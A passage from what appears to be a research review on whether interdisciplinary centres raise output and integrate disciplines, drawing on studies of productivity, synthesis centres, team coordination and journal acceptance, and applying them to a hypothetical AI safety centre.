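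One explanation for the lower output is that slower workers prefer interdisciplinary research. To check this, Leahey and colleagues compared each scientist's output in different years. The same person published less in years with a higher interdisciplinarity score, but the draft's estimate is only about 1.4 per cent fewer articles for each 0.1 increase in the score. Some of the career-long difference in output may therefore arise because slower workers choose interdisciplinary research. But the yearly estimate is probably too low, because scientists averaged only about three articles a year, which makes a single year's score noisy, and much of the work on an article happens before the year it appears.

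Scientists who published separately in several fields published more papers, not fewer. Leahey and colleagues identified them by pooling each scientist's references over a whole career before calculating the score. The result is weaker than the main one, as it is significant only at the 10 per cent level in the draft. The causation may also run the other way, because people who write more articles have more chances to cite different fields. Still, a centre that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish may be encouraging multidisciplinary work, even if its founders wanted the disciplines to integrate.

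The distance between fields also affects how much a researcher publishes. When Leahey and colleagues counted the fields a scientist cited without considering how far apart they were, scientists who cited more fields published more. By this logic, a machine learning researcher would lose little time working with a security specialist but could lose a lot working with a political theorist.

Most of the loss in productivity seems to arise during the research itself, and Leahey and colleagues found little sign that journals' decisions explain it. In a survey about 68 recent papers, researchers whose papers were more interdisciplinary reported less clear communication and more trouble generating ideas, although these differences were at best marginally significant. The loss was smaller when researchers worked repeatedly with the same co-authors, though again this was significant only at the 10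 per cent level in the draft. Leahey (2017), in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, takes this to mean that people get used to working with one another, whatever their fields. It may also be that only pairs who work well together write a second paper.

Learning another field is slow even for people who work alone. Leahey and David McBee interviewed 18 tenured humanities scholars who had won fellowships to train in a second discipline, and 78 per cent said that their interdisciplinary work took more time. In the National Academies' *Measuring Convergence in Science and Engineering* (2021), Leahey recounted that one scholar said of the gap in their publications, "It looks like I went into a coma or something". A philosopher who joins an AI centre to learn machine learning should probably expect a similar delay.

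### Whether centres reduced the cost

A centre might make interdisciplinary work easier by providing introductions, shared staff or a sympathetic director. Leahey and colleagues tested this by comparing the articles each scientist wrote in the five years before their centre was founded with those from the five years after. Interdisciplinary work was still associated with fewer articles and more citations, and neither relationship changed significantly after scientists joined a centre. The scientists' articles became slightly more interdisciplinary, but so did research in general over those years.

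This is the most direct evidence that affiliation alone doesn't help people integrate disciplines, but it is not very strong. It comes from the draft, and Leahey left it out of later summaries of the study. There may also be a modest effect even though the result isn't statistically significant. And because the test divides articles by the date the centre was founded, it would count some articles that late joiners wrote before joining as coming after affiliation, which would make a real change harder to detect.

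The study can't show whether centres raise their members' total output, because everyone in it was a member. Other researchers have looked at that question by comparing members with non-members.

### Who joins

Centre members were already unusual before they joined. *Risks and Rewards of an Interdisciplinary Research Path* (Rhoten and Parker, 2004) reports that graduate students and full professors were overrepresented in interdisciplinary programmes relative to their numbers elsewhere. Full professors usually have an established publication record and less to fear from a department's promotion committee. The centre scientists Leahey and colleagues studied were also older and more productive than US scientists in general.

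A medical research programme in Milwaukee gives the clearest measure of this selection effect. It helps doctors, scientists and patients form teams around a health problem, and the teams then compete for internal funding. Of the 44 teams formed by 2023, 22 had won funding. *Integrated clinical research ensembles* (Tarima, Meurer and colleagues, 2025) compares the monthly publications of 187 academics in these teams with those of 1,767 colleagues who never joined one.

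Future team members already published 87 per cent more than their colleagues. When a team formed but had no funding yet, its members' publication rate did not change significantly (the estimate was a 13 per cent fall). After the team won funding, its members published 72 per cent more than before they joined.

The 72 per cent probably exaggerates the effect of the money, so it is weak evidence that money works and membership doesn't. The teams had to compete, and the judges may have picked those that were about to publish a lot anyway. Tarima and colleagues note that output rose almost as soon as the funding arrived, which they attribute to the work that teams had done while preparing their applications. Papers usually take longer than that, so some must have been under way already. A comparison with the 22 teams that didn't win would help to separate the effect of the money from the judges'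 choice. The study also counts a paper once for each author at the participating institutions, so one paper by twelve team members adds twelve to the count.

### Selection and effect at Stanford

Papers are only part of what centres are supposed to produce. Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues (2018), in *Superstars in the making?*, followed academics at Stanford University from 1993 to 2014 and looked at a much wider range of outcomes:

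- publications, grants and inventions
- students taught, and doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers advised
- media mentions, awards and position in the university's collaboration network
- money from various funding sources

They related each person's affiliation with interdisciplinary centres in one year to these outcomes in the next. They also distinguished weak from strong affiliation, which matters because many centres list people who rarely take part. If a centre changes its members' work, strong affiliates should generally change more than weak ones. That pattern alone wouldn't prove an effect, since the most energetic people may also choose to affiliate more strongly.

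Biancani and colleagues found that centres attracted academics who were already productive, and that joining then increased their activity further on a broad range of outcomes. The increase was greater than for departments or for older kinds of interdisciplinary membership, such as joint appointments. Leahey and colleagues' draft cites an earlier analysis of Stanford in which academics who took a joint appointment became less productive. The two results are compatible, because a joint appointment can bring the duties of two departments, while a centre may require very little of its members.

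Measuring affiliation a year before the outcome helps establish which came first. If Maria joins a centre in 2004 and appears in the newspapers more often in 2005, the coverage can't have caused her to join. But she may have joined because she had just made a discovery bound to attract attention. A one-year gap is also short for publications, since many papers published in 2005 would have been well advanced before she joined. The evidence is more convincing for outcomes that a centre can change quickly, such as media mentions, because a centre with a press officer can put a member in touch with journalists within weeks.

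The broader outcomes matter for AI safety. A lawyer who writes no more papers than before after joining a centre, but supervises two doctoral students in machine learning, may have contributed more to the field than the publication count shows. But Stanford is a rich university with strong departments, and a centre elsewhere may not be able to offer its members the same contacts or money.

### Comparing members with other researchers

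Three smaller studies also found that centre members collaborate more, but they disagree somewhat about what else changes.

*Faculty publication productivity, collaboration, and grants velocity* (Gaughan and Ponomariov, 2008) used CVs to compare scientists in a centre programme mandated by the US Congress with scientists outside it. Affiliated scientists collaborated more, which raised their publication output, but they won grants more slowly. Gaughan and Ponomariov warn that the slower grants may offset the gain in publications. A CV covers a whole career, so it can show what members did before joining, and the comparison group can show whether output was rising for everyone. But this design can't rule out that people join when they have new collaborations in mind.

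*Influencing scientists' collaboration and productivity patterns through new institutions* (Ponomariov and Boardman, 2010) tracked the publications of scientists at one large, well-established centre and found that affiliation raised overall output and led to more work with other disciplines, institutions and sectors. With this design, an ordinary mid-career rise in output can look like an effect of the centre. We can also learn little from one mature centre about the centres that closed after three years.

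The National Institute for Mathematical and Biological Synthesis (NIMBioS) brings mathematicians and biologists together in much the same way as the synthesis centres in ecology. In *Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns*, Bishop, Huck and colleagues (2014) found that NIMBioS had a significant positive effect on participants' collaborations and a moderate one on whether they published in new fields. These outcomes are better evidence of integration than a count of papers, although a mathematician can publish in a biology journal without using much biology.

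Bishop and colleagues then interviewed the participants whose behaviour had changed most. They credited organised leadership, a positive atmosphere, splitting into smaller groups, and the chance to work with people they would not otherwise have met. The last is a plausible way for a centre to have an effect of its own. But people who hardly changed may have had equally good leaders, and interviews with those who changed most can't show whether they did.

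Comparing members with non-members can also understate a centre's effect. Stark, Rambaran and McFarland (2020) studied 2,631 academics at a large private US university and found that people who bridged fields formed the hub of collaboration, and that their style of research spread to others over time. If a centre's members pass on what they learn to colleagues outside it, those colleagues change too, and the difference between the two groups shrinks.

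### Tobacco research centres and individual grants

*Assessing the Value of Team Science* (Hall, Stokols and colleagues, 2012) came close to testing whether a funder with a fixed budget should pay for a centre or for separate projects. It studied six US centres that combined disciplines to research tobacco use and were funded continuously from 1999 to 2009. Each centre had to run at least three main projects, train researchers, fund pilot studies and provide shared services such as statistics.

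Hall and colleagues compared the centres' 39 main projects with two groups of ordinary tobacco research grants. The first group was 21 grants that each lasted ten years, as the centres did. The second was 39 grants that matched the centres' projects in length and funding period. Tobacco scientists checked that the grants were similar in topic and scope.

| | Centres | Ten-year grants | Grants matched to projects |
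|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in year 2 | 6 | 28 | 9 |
| Papers over ten years | 579 | 359 | 251 |
| Average co-authors per paper | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Average journal impact factor | 3.82 | 3.78 | 4.10 |
| Papers per project per year | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.01 |

The centres published fewer papers than the ten-year grants at first and overtook them only in the fifth year. Hall and colleagues think the centres needed time to set up training and shared services, and to agree on goals and a common language. Over ten years the centres published about 60 per cent more papers, but in journals that were no more influential, as measured by impact factor (roughly how often a journal's recent articles are cited).

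Nearly all of the centres' lead over the ten-year grants seems to come from work outside their main projects. Thirty-three of these projects lasted five years and six lasted ten, a total of 225 project-years. At 1.66 papers a year, that is roughly 370 papers, about the same as the 359 from the ten-year grants. The centres' other 200 or so papers came from shared services, pilot studies and collaborations between centres. These activities cost money, and the study doesn't compare papers per dollar, so it doesn't show that a funder would get more research for the same amount by choosing a centre.

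But the centres' output was more reliable. Only one of their 39 projects produced no papers, compared with ten of the 39 matched grants. One scientist held two exceptionally productive ten-year grants, and without them the ten-year grants would have averaged 1.09 papers a year instead of 1.70. Hall and colleagues suggest that regular meetings, site visits and a formal review halfway through kept the centres' projects on track. If so, the centres benefited from supervision as well as from mixing disciplines, and a funder could supervise individual grants more closely without creating a centre.

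This is a better design than simply comparing members with non-members, because the projects were similar, including in length. But the National Cancer Institute, which funded the centres, still chose which teams would run them, and it employed several of the study's authors.

### What members say

Members themselves are enthusiastic. Bolger (2020), in *A study of faculty perceptions and engagement with interdisciplinary research*, surveyed 209 academics at sustainability institutes at Arizona State, Columbia and Cornell. On average across the institutes, 84 per cent said that affiliation had given them more opportunities to work outside their discipline than their own department would have. (The figure was lowest at Arizona State, which had the most respondents, so counting every respondent equally gives about 81 per cent.)

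This is weaker evidence of an effect than the percentage suggests. Between a quarter and a half of the members at each institute completed the survey, and those who found their institute useless were probably less likely to respond. Membership was mostly voluntary, so people who dislike interdisciplinary work had little reason to join. The survey had no comparison group, and opportunities to collaborate don't always lead to finished research. Bolger also asks how far the results apply beyond these three institutes.

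The survey is more useful for finding out what members value. Respondents most often said the institute's support was "sometimes important" to their interdisciplinary research, which is less favourable than the headline figure. When asked to choose the three most important kinds of support, 81 per cent included seed funding, 67 per cent an open and collaborative environment, and only 19 per cent shared space. Some respondents complained that seed grants had gone to projects that were interdisciplinary in name only. A centre could therefore satisfy its members and raise their output without integrating any disciplines.

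### What an AI centre could expect from affiliation alone

Suppose a university opens an AI safety centre by inviting thirty professors from computer science, law and philosophy to list it on their web pages. The centre gives them a mailing list and a monthly seminar, but no grants, staff or time off teaching. If it attracts the same sort of people as the Milwaukee programme, its members will already be publishing nearly twice as much as their colleagues when it opens, before it could have affected their work.

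Some of the thirty would probably meet people they'd otherwise never have worked with, as participants at NIMBioS did. The university could reasonably expect a few new collaborations at most in the first years. A lawyer and a computer scientist writing together for the first time would probably publish less while they learned each other's methods, and nothing in Leahey and colleagues' results suggests that sharing a centre would prevent this. Professors who kept writing separate papers would look more productive in the meantime. If the university wants integrated work, it should care more about whether the same pairs write a second and third paper than about how many names are on the list.

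What the centre does with its members probably matters more than membership itself. Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland found that a centre's mission, building, leadership and way of dividing tasks affected how members worked together, and therefore what they produced. Adding money and staff would make the centre more like the tobacco centres, but those didn't overtake the matched grants until their third year, or the ten-year grants until their fifth. A delay like that would be a bigger problem in AI, where a model can be obsolete before a study of it appears.

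Even a university that commits seriously to interdisciplinary research may produce more of it without producing better research. Leahey told the National Academies workshop that she and Sondra Barringer had measured how much of the structure of about 160 US research universities consisted of centres and interdisciplinary departments. Universities with more of these later published more interdisciplinary papers and won more interdisciplinary grants from the National Institutes of Health, though not from the National Science Foundation. These universities had no measurable advantage in highly cited researchers or in articles in *Nature* and *Science*. Those are narrow measures of quality, and they wouldn't count a test that an AI company adopted or a report that changed a law. But a university can't assume that opening a centre will produce such results.

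## How teams come to integrate their work, and what stops them

People from different disciplines can share a budget and a building without depending on each other's work. *Research Team Integration* (Balakrishnan, Kiesler and colleagues, 2011) sorts research teams into three kinds. In a co-acting team, members work on separate parts of a subject and need little from one another. In a coordinated team, members also work separately, but they plan around each other and pass results along. In an integrated team, members combine their ideas and develop the research together.

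Suppose a computer scientist, a psychologist and a lawyer want to study whether chatbots help criminals defraud old people. If they only co-act, they write three papers: one on how often chatbots agree to write fraudulent messages, one on why people believe such messages, and one on who is liable. If they coordinate, the computer scientist sends the chatbots' messages to the psychologist, who tests how many people believe them. If they integrate their work, they might learn that people mostly believe messages that name a relative, and rebuild the chatbot test around those. They would then choose which safeguards to compare based on the lawyer's view of what precautions a company should take. The co-acting team's papers would all fail the removal test. The coordinated team's experiment would pass it, but the lawyer's paper would still be separate.

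A team that sets out to integrate its work can end up co-acting because of what happens at any stage, from choosing a problem to writing the paper.

### Choosing a problem

Almost any paper fits a theme as broad as "AI and society", so researchers can contribute without each other's help. The sociologist Diana Rhoten complained in 2005 that interdisciplinary centres tend to organise themselves around such catch-all themes instead of specific problems.

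A specific problem isn't enough, though. *The Patterning of Collaborative Behavior and Knowledge Culminations in Interdisciplinary Research Centers* (Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland, 2019) draws on two years of observation and interviews with 53 active members of three centres at one US university, given in the paper as the Biotech Center, the Environmental Center and the Premature Birth Center. The Premature Birth Center had by far the most specific goal, to understand premature birth and make it rarer, but its members were the least committed of the three groups.

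The reason seems to be how the directors recruited them. The directors chose geneticists, immunologists and other specialists whose skills might help, but many of them had never worked on premature birth and didn't see how their research related to it. Some left, and one scientist suspected that certain colleagues were there mainly to make grant applications look good. The other two centres had broad missions (human health and the environment) but recruited people who already cared about them. Of the 19 people interviewed at the Environmental Center, 11 described their earlier work as environmental and another four had come because their interests were moving that way.

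A broad theme can work if members find specific problems within it that they want to solve together. This is hard because a joint project rarely benefits every discipline equally. A hydrologist at the Environmental Center said that in one project "the advancement in hydrology was trivial", and that the project was valuable because it helped a soil chemist. The computer scientist in the fraud project might likewise learn nothing new about machine learning.

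The National Academies recommend that leaders list a project's tasks, and the skills each one needs, before they choose a team. They also admit that scientists often form a team around a vague common interest first and work out the project later. A team like that will be tempted to pick a theme broad enough for everyone to continue their existing work.

### Finding a common vocabulary

Disciplines often use the same word for different things. A statistician may use *bias* for any systematic error in an estimate, while a lawyer is more likely to mean unfair treatment. They could agree that a model is biased and not notice for months that they mean different problems. The National Academies advise teams to write a shared glossary, teach each other the main concepts of their fields and choose a new term if they can't agree on an old one.

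A common vocabulary won't help if people don't use it to tell each other anything new. Research on groups has found that they spend too much time on what everyone already knows and too little on what only one member knows. This is a particular problem for interdisciplinary teams, because they invite a lawyer, for example, to learn what only the lawyer knows. A doctor at the Premature Birth Center told Mäkinen and colleagues that he had years of experience with the clinical problem, but that either he couldn't get it across to the scientists or they didn't think it mattered. He lost interest in the project.

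A team that communicates well can still let one discipline choose all the questions and methods. Researchers who study teams call this disciplinary capture. In the fraud project, it would happen if the psychologist and the lawyer labelled data for an experiment that the computer scientist had already designed.

Short workshops don't seem to solve these problems. The National Academies describe one that trained academics from several disciplines over two half-days. Afterwards the participants rated themselves as more ready to collaborate, but no clearer about their team's roles, goals or procedures. Hawk and colleagues (2024) compared early-career researchers who attended an "innovation lab", a workshop for developing joint projects, with others who took part in an institute's normal activities. They found little or no difference in attitudes to collaboration or in research output, although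 those who attended the lab were more likely to say they intended to apply for grants.

Longer training looks more promising. From 1998 to 2013 the US National Science Foundation funded interdisciplinary doctoral programmes in which students took courses outside their field and had mentors from other disciplines. These students' dissertations tended to draw on more disciplines than those of other students. Part of the difference is probably because students who apply to an interdisciplinary programme are likely to want to write an interdisciplinary dissertation.

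### Dividing the work

The easiest way to divide a project is to give each discipline its own part. At the Premature Birth Center, the directors set up four areas of inquiry, each with its own methods and monthly meeting. They expected people to mix within and between them, but the areas became isolated from one another, and most of the first projects stayed inside individual laboratories.

Pressure from the centre's funder to show continuous progress made this worse, because each laboratory could get results fastest by running the kind of study it already knew how to run. Half of the scientists interviewed at the centre said that their projects for it were much like their ordinary work, except that the subject was now premature birth. The directors later replaced the four areas with two larger groups, one for people who analyse data and one for people who work with biological specimens,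 and planned for many members to belong to both.

Teams still need to divide their work. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 collaborations funded by the National Science Foundation. They looked at how the researchers coordinated and at the results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Dividing responsibility for tasks and transferring knowledge among the investigators predicted good results especially well.

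A team needs to divide responsibility and also share what its members learn. If members divide responsibility but don't share what they learn, they will finish separate parts that don't fit together. If they share everything but nobody is responsible for anything, the parts may never get finished. In the fraud project, the computer scientist and the psychologist could each run their own experiment, but one of them would also have to be assigned the job of changing the chatbot test when the psychologist's results came in, because that job belongs to neither discipline and nobody would do it by default.

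Cummings and Kiesler found a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, because a project that is going well gives its members more knowledge to transfer. The outcomes they studied also don't measure integration, since a co-acting team can train students and build tools well.

### Distance between universities and within buildings

Cummings and Kiesler had earlier studied 62 US-funded collaborations and found that the number of universities involved, rather than the number of disciplines, predicted poor coordination. This favours interdisciplinary centres, which can put several disciplines in one university. But good coordination doesn't guarantee integration, because a lawyer and an engineer who work down the hall from each other can meet every deadline and still produce two separate reports.

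The larger study also found that collaborations with more universities had fewer coordination activities and poorer results. Cummings and Kiesler used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two things runs through a third, and found that insufficient coordination explained why collaborations with more universities had poorer results. If so, a project with five universities should do about as well as one with two, provided its members coordinate as much. However, a mediation analysis can't rule out a common cause, such as an overstretched leader who might both invite too many universities and neglect to coordinate them.

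*Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) lists some reasons why distance causes trouble. People who work far apart have fewer informal conversations, less common ground and less idea of what their colleagues are doing. They also face more delays, misunderstandings and local distractions. Universities may differ in which journals they value and how they treat authorship and promotion, so two members of a team can want different things from the same paper.

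The National Academies are more optimistic, saying that teams that cross disciplines, organisations or long distances often have better results and more impact. Both findings could be true if collaborations between universities fail more often but the successful ones are unusually influential. Such collaborations would look bad in a study of funded projects and good in a study of published papers, which leaves out projects that never produced a paper.

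Putting everyone in one building helps only if they run into each other. The Biotech Center's building had a coffee shop and open laboratories side by side, with the professors' offices in the middle of the laboratories. Half of the members interviewed described the coffee shop as a prime place to start collaborations, and one professor joined several major grants within months of moving in. The Environmental Center's building had a similar coffee shop, but none of its members mentioned it. Its laboratories were in the basement, away from the offices, and one researcher complained of long hallways, frosted glass and too few stairwells. The planners had arranged the offices by subject, such as oceans or fresh water, and one member said that half the people there might as well have been in "a totally different universe".

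The Environmental Center's members collaborated anyway, because many of its founders were already friends. They had dinner together and were godparents to each other's children. Mäkinen and colleagues point out that the collaboration may not last, since new members don't have these friendships when they join.

According to the National Academies, Gibbs and colleagues (2024) also tracked the ideas that more than 48,000 IT professionals at an Indian firm submitted to an internal scheme. When staff moved from the office to working at home, the average quality of the ideas fell but the number didn't. When the firm switched to hybrid work, the number fell too. The researchers think this was at least partly because staff had fewer chance conversations. That explanation fits what the Biotech Center's members said about their coffee shop, although suggesting improvements to an employer is quite different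 from doing research with someone in another discipline.

### Who joins the results

Someone eventually has to combine the separate results into one piece of work. A different group of people did this at each of the three centres, and Mäkinen and colleagues argue that this difference, together with each centre's mission and building, led to a different kind of result.

| | Biotech Center | Environmental Center | Premature Birth Center |
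|---|---|---|---|
| Did the mission match members' interests? | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Where members met | Open laboratories and a coffee shop | Mostly outside work, as friends | Weekly meetings |
| Who combined the disciplines | Students and postdoctoral researchers | Professors | The directors |
| Typical result | A product | A new way of seeing a problem | Papers that the directors put together |

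At the Biotech Center, students and postdoctoral researchers led most projects and spent long periods in each other's laboratories. They learned the skills of both fields, so each person could combine them. In one project, two professors and their shared students shrank a $500,000 tabletop microscope, which patients had to crawl under, into a handheld device. The professors were starting a company together.

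At the Environmental Center, professors integrated the work. Each contributed a part that the others could follow but couldn't have done themselves. They typically produced a framework that showed an environmental problem in a new way, and half of those interviewed said that working together had changed how they understood or framed such problems. One climate scientist, for instance, chose research questions differently after spending time with economists. New ways of understanding a problem are a form of integration too, though they're harder to see than a new device and probably harder to get funding for.

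The Premature Birth Center's directors talked to each laboratory, picked out the findings that fitted together and combined them in joint papers. A team whose members otherwise work separately can produce an integrated paper this way. But the scientists sometimes hesitated to be named as authors because they feared having to defend methods they didn't understand, and the directors had to explain the rest of the paper to them. Mäkinen and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would last if the directors left.

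The comparison can't show that every centre should let its students lead, because it covered only three centres, which differed in several ways at once. The Biotech Center combined fields that were already close, such as biology, bioengineering and biophysics, while the Environmental Center's members ranged from hydrologists to lawyers. A student can learn two kinds of laboratory work more easily than hydrology and law. The Biotech Center also hired people who already had a record of interdisciplinary work, which is a selection effect. Mäkinen and colleagues interviewed only active members, some of whom the directors had recommended, so the sample mostly leaves out people who had given up on each centre.

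At an AI centre, student-led projects would probably work best between fairly close fields, such as machine learning and security. A project that joins machine learning to constitutional law may have to rely on professors who trust each other, or on a director who understands both fields.

### How a synthesis centre works

Synthesis centres deal with several of these problems at once. The National Science Foundation and the State of California funded the first one, the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis, in 1995. By 2017 there were nearly two dozen centres on the same model around the world, and the US alone had spent about $150 million on them. Hackett and colleagues describe how a project works:

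1. A scientist writes a short proposal about a specific question, such as how best to rescue a depleted fishery.
2. The same scientist picks a group of 6 to 20 people with complementary expertise, who can come from anywhere in the world. They often include officials or people who manage natural resources, and the leader pays some attention to whether they are likely to work well together.
3. A scientific advisory board chooses among the competing proposals.
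4. The group meets at the centre for several days at a time, on several occasions over two to three years. Members are away from their normal duties and also spend their free time together.
5. Between meetings they go home, stay in touch and work on their parts of the project.

The leader chooses the team after the question is set, so they can pick the people needed to answer it. Members can decline the invitation, so fewer should join without caring about the subject. They come from many universities but do much of their thinking in one room, which may avoid some of the problems that Cummings and Kiesler found.

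Researchers who watched these groups over several years saw junior scientists speak to senior ones as equals. The groups switched rapidly between suggesting ideas and criticising them, which the observers called "peer review on the fly". In the fraud project, this would let the psychologist point out over lunch that nobody over seventy would believe a message, before the computer scientist spent three months testing it.

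The synthesis-group model would need some changes for research on AI. These groups mainly combine existing data, whereas finding out what a new AI system can do usually requires new experiments. Two to three years is also a long time in AI research. The approach seems better suited to slower questions, such as what people who investigate AI failures could learn from decades of accident investigation in aviation and medicine.

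### Whether synthesis centres synthesise

Besides counting citations, Hackett and colleagues tested whether the centres' papers really bring more topics together. Their 1,526 papers came from the two longest-running centres, and the 385,566 articles in the reference corpus came from leading journals in ecology and related fields and from general science journals. (The article's tables give 396,852.)

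To find the topics, Hackett and colleagues used a program that groups words that often occur together in titles, abstracts and keywords. If "larvae", "reef" and "spawning" often appear in the same papers, the program treats them as signs of one topic. It found 152 meaningful topics and estimated how much of each paper was about each one. The team could then measure the diversity of a paper's topics, much as others measure the diversity of its references.

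| Average per paper | Synthesis centres | Reference corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Number of topics (variety) | 6.75 | 6.18 |
| Evenness | 0.855 | 0.812 |
| Distance between topics (disparity) | 0.417 | 0.461 |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The centres' papers covered more topics and covered them more evenly, but the topics were closer together. These differences roughly cancel out in the Rao-Stirling score, which is almost the same for both groups. The centres therefore seem good at combining neighbouring subjects, but there is no sign that they combine very distant ones.

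The difference in variety is also small. After adjustment for the numbers of authors, institutions and references, the main topic and other factors, the centres' papers covered about 0.2 more topics, or 3 per cent more than the average paper. Hackett and colleagues call this effect substantial and say it equals that of adding six authors. That appears to be a slip, because in their results papers with more authors covered slightly fewer topics. Adding six institutions would match the effect, but only because each additional institution is associated with such a small increase.

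In Hackett and colleagues' model, broader papers received slightly fewer citations. Each additional topic was associated with about 2.5 per cent fewer, and a Rao-Stirling score 0.1 higher with about 4 per cent fewer. Yet 12.7 per cent of the centres' papers were among the most-cited 5 per cent, compared with 5.9 per cent of the reference corpus. The centres' papers covered half a topic more on average, which in the model corresponds to about 1 per cent fewer citations, so breadth can't explain their success.

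Something else made these papers popular, possibly the meetings or the advisory board's choice of proposals. Papers that combine existing data may also attract more citations than papers that report a single new study. Hackett and colleagues conclude that physical centres and face-to-face groups still have a place, which may well be true, but they didn't compare groups that met in person with similar groups that met online.

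### Why topics and references give different answers

The link between breadth and fewer citations seems to contradict Leahey and colleagues' finding that, among scientists with the same number of articles, those with more diverse references were cited more.

One likely reason is that a paper's references show which fields it draws on, while its title and abstract show what it is about. For example, a paper on fish stocks that borrows a forecasting method from economics may cite many economists, so its references are diverse. But its abstract is entirely about fish, and fisheries scientists can easily see why it matters. A paper whose abstract covers fish, tourism, coastal law and climate has diverse topics, but each group of readers may find only a quarter of it relevant. If papers of the first kind are cited more than papers of the second, citations will tend to rise with the diversity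 of references and fall with the diversity of topics.

The statistical adjustments may also matter. Hackett and colleagues adjusted for the length of the reference list, and every ten additional references were associated with about 12 per cent more citations. A paper that draws on several fields usually needs a longer list, so the adjustment could hide part of the benefit of drawing on them. Another difference is that Leahey and colleagues compared scientists, whereas Hackett and colleagues compared individual papers.

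Hackett and colleagues were surprised by their result and suggest that the topic measure or the choice of adjustments could explain it. They hadn't checked the measure against other evidence about the same papers, and they warn that citations may understate the visibility of interdisciplinary work. Covering several topics also isn't the same as integrating them, so the study doesn't show that integration puts readers off.

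### Evidence from teams outside science

Most of the practical advice on running interdisciplinary teams comes from research on other kinds of team, as the National Academies say in their 2025 report. Much of that research covers teams in general, in settings such as companies, hospitals and the military. The committee that wrote the report reviewed the research and heard from experts, and it describes much of the evidence for its recommended practices as "anecdotal or correlational".

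Science teams are hard to study. A researcher has to recruit the whole team and follow it for years, and scientists are often too busy to take part or sceptical of social science methods. Funders pay for science teams but rarely for research on them, according to the National Academies.

The evidence is strongest for debriefs, in which a team meets after a milestone to discuss what went well, what went badly and what to change. The National Academies cite a review by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), which combined many studies and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent. A later review found a larger effect. Nearly all of these teams were outside science, and many could soon use what they had learned. A surgical team may repeat an operation the next day, while a research team may never run the same experiment again. But debriefs seem to work especially well for complex,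 ambiguous tasks with no built-in feedback, and a lot of research involves such tasks.

The evidence for team charters is more mixed. A charter is a written agreement on goals, roles and procedures, and it can also cover authorship and how to handle disputes. Most studies of charters were done on students or on teams outside science. Teams with charters tend to communicate better and be more satisfied, but charters usually don't improve performance directly. They seem to help when the team also has the right expertise or a good plan for the task.

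Other advice has less evidence behind it. For example, some teams draw a shared diagram of their problem to help them combine their ideas. There are signs that this changes attitudes, but nobody has tested it rigorously. The committee says that some of its recommendations rest on its members' own judgement. Even the good studies of debriefs and charters measured how well teams performed, not whether they integrated their disciplines.

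### The conditions with the most support

The best evidence from studies of actual research teams supports dividing responsibility clearly and making sure that knowledge passes between the people responsible. This evidence is correlational and comes from 491 projects. The same research supports keeping the number of universities small, or else paying for the extra coordination. A centre could therefore ask everyone who applies for seed money to name the person who will combine the results and to say when that person will first see everyone's data. In 2015 the National Academies similarly recommended that funders require interdisciplinary teams to explain in their proposals how they will integrate their disciplines throughout the project.

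Reasonable evidence supports choosing a specific question first, inviting people who want to answer it, and bringing them together repeatedly for several days at a time. Synthesis centres do all of this, and their papers are highly cited, but nobody has separated the effect of the meetings from the effect of choosing good proposals. The interviews at the three centres also suggest that people integrate their work more readily when they care about the problem and meet often.

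Debriefs are worth trying because they take little effort and work well elsewhere. Glossaries also take little effort, though the case for them is mostly common sense. A new building is much harder to justify, since the Environmental Center had one and its members still made their best connections over dinner.

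## How reviewers, universities and funders judge interdisciplinary work

Most of the people who decide whether to publish, fund or reward interdisciplinary work are experts in one discipline. Interdisciplinary researchers often complain that they lose out, and the evidence partly supports them. The penalty seems to be small at scientific journals, larger in some grant competitions, and most serious for people who don't yet have a permanent post.

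### Journals

*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) covers 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 physical science journals between 2018 and 2022. The publisher that owned all the journals shared its decisions on both rejected and accepted manuscripts. Most earlier studies covered only published papers, so they couldn't show whether journals had turned interdisciplinary work away.

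Each manuscript got two diversity scores, one for the topics in its title and abstract and one for its references. Both scores use a formula equivalent to Rao-Stirling diversity. Manuscripts whose references were one standard deviation more diverse were 0.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted, while those whose topics were one standard deviation more diverse were 1.2 points less likely. Both differences are small compared with the overall acceptance rate, which was a little over half.

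These figures probably understate both associations, because papers on broad topics tend to have broad references and the two effects partly cancel out. When Xiang and colleagues put both scores into one model, the estimate for topics grew by about 70 per cent and the estimate for references more than doubled. Broad references can make up for a broad topic. In the full model, a paper one standard deviation above average on both scores did slightly better than an average paper, but would have done better still with the same references and a narrower topic.

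The team studying how chatbots help criminals defraud old people could present their work as a result about chatbot safeguards and cite psychologists for the methods, or they could write an abstract about safeguards, trust and ageing. The research is the same, but the first version would probably do better at a computer science journal. Journals therefore seem to influence how authors describe integrated work more than whether they do it. Citations follow a similar pattern. Leahey and colleagues found a citation benefit from diverse references, while Hackett and colleagues found a small citation penalty for diverse topics.

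The results also differed by type of journal. The publisher listed 28 of the 62 journals as interdisciplinary or under several subjects, and at these journals both kinds of diversity were associated with better outcomes. At the 34 single-discipline journals, both were associated with a lower chance of acceptance, although reviewers were still more favourable to papers with diverse references. Xiang and colleagues advise authors to cite widely wherever they submit, but editors' decisions at the single-discipline journals don't support that advice.

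The study may have missed part of the penalty because it largely leaves out manuscripts that never came out anywhere. The publisher received 224,259 manuscripts, but Xiang and colleagues could score only those that also appeared in a public database. They also had no direct measure of quality, so they adjusted for the authors' publication records.

There seems to be no comparable study of AI conferences or policy journals, and the results may not carry over well. Xiang and colleagues warn that combinations of very distant fields, such as physical and social science, were scarce in their data, so the penalty for combining machine learning with law could be larger. Most reviewers at general AI conferences are machine learning researchers, and Silva and Oduro found that nearly all safety papers there use automated metrics. A reviewer who rarely sees anything else may not know how to judge a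 study based on forty interviews. The specialist ethics conferences are more likely to resemble the interdisciplinary journals, because they exist to publish interdisciplinary work. Policy journals could be more or less receptive to it. Their readers care more about the policy question than about where the method came from, but an editor may struggle to find someone who can check the code.

### Grants

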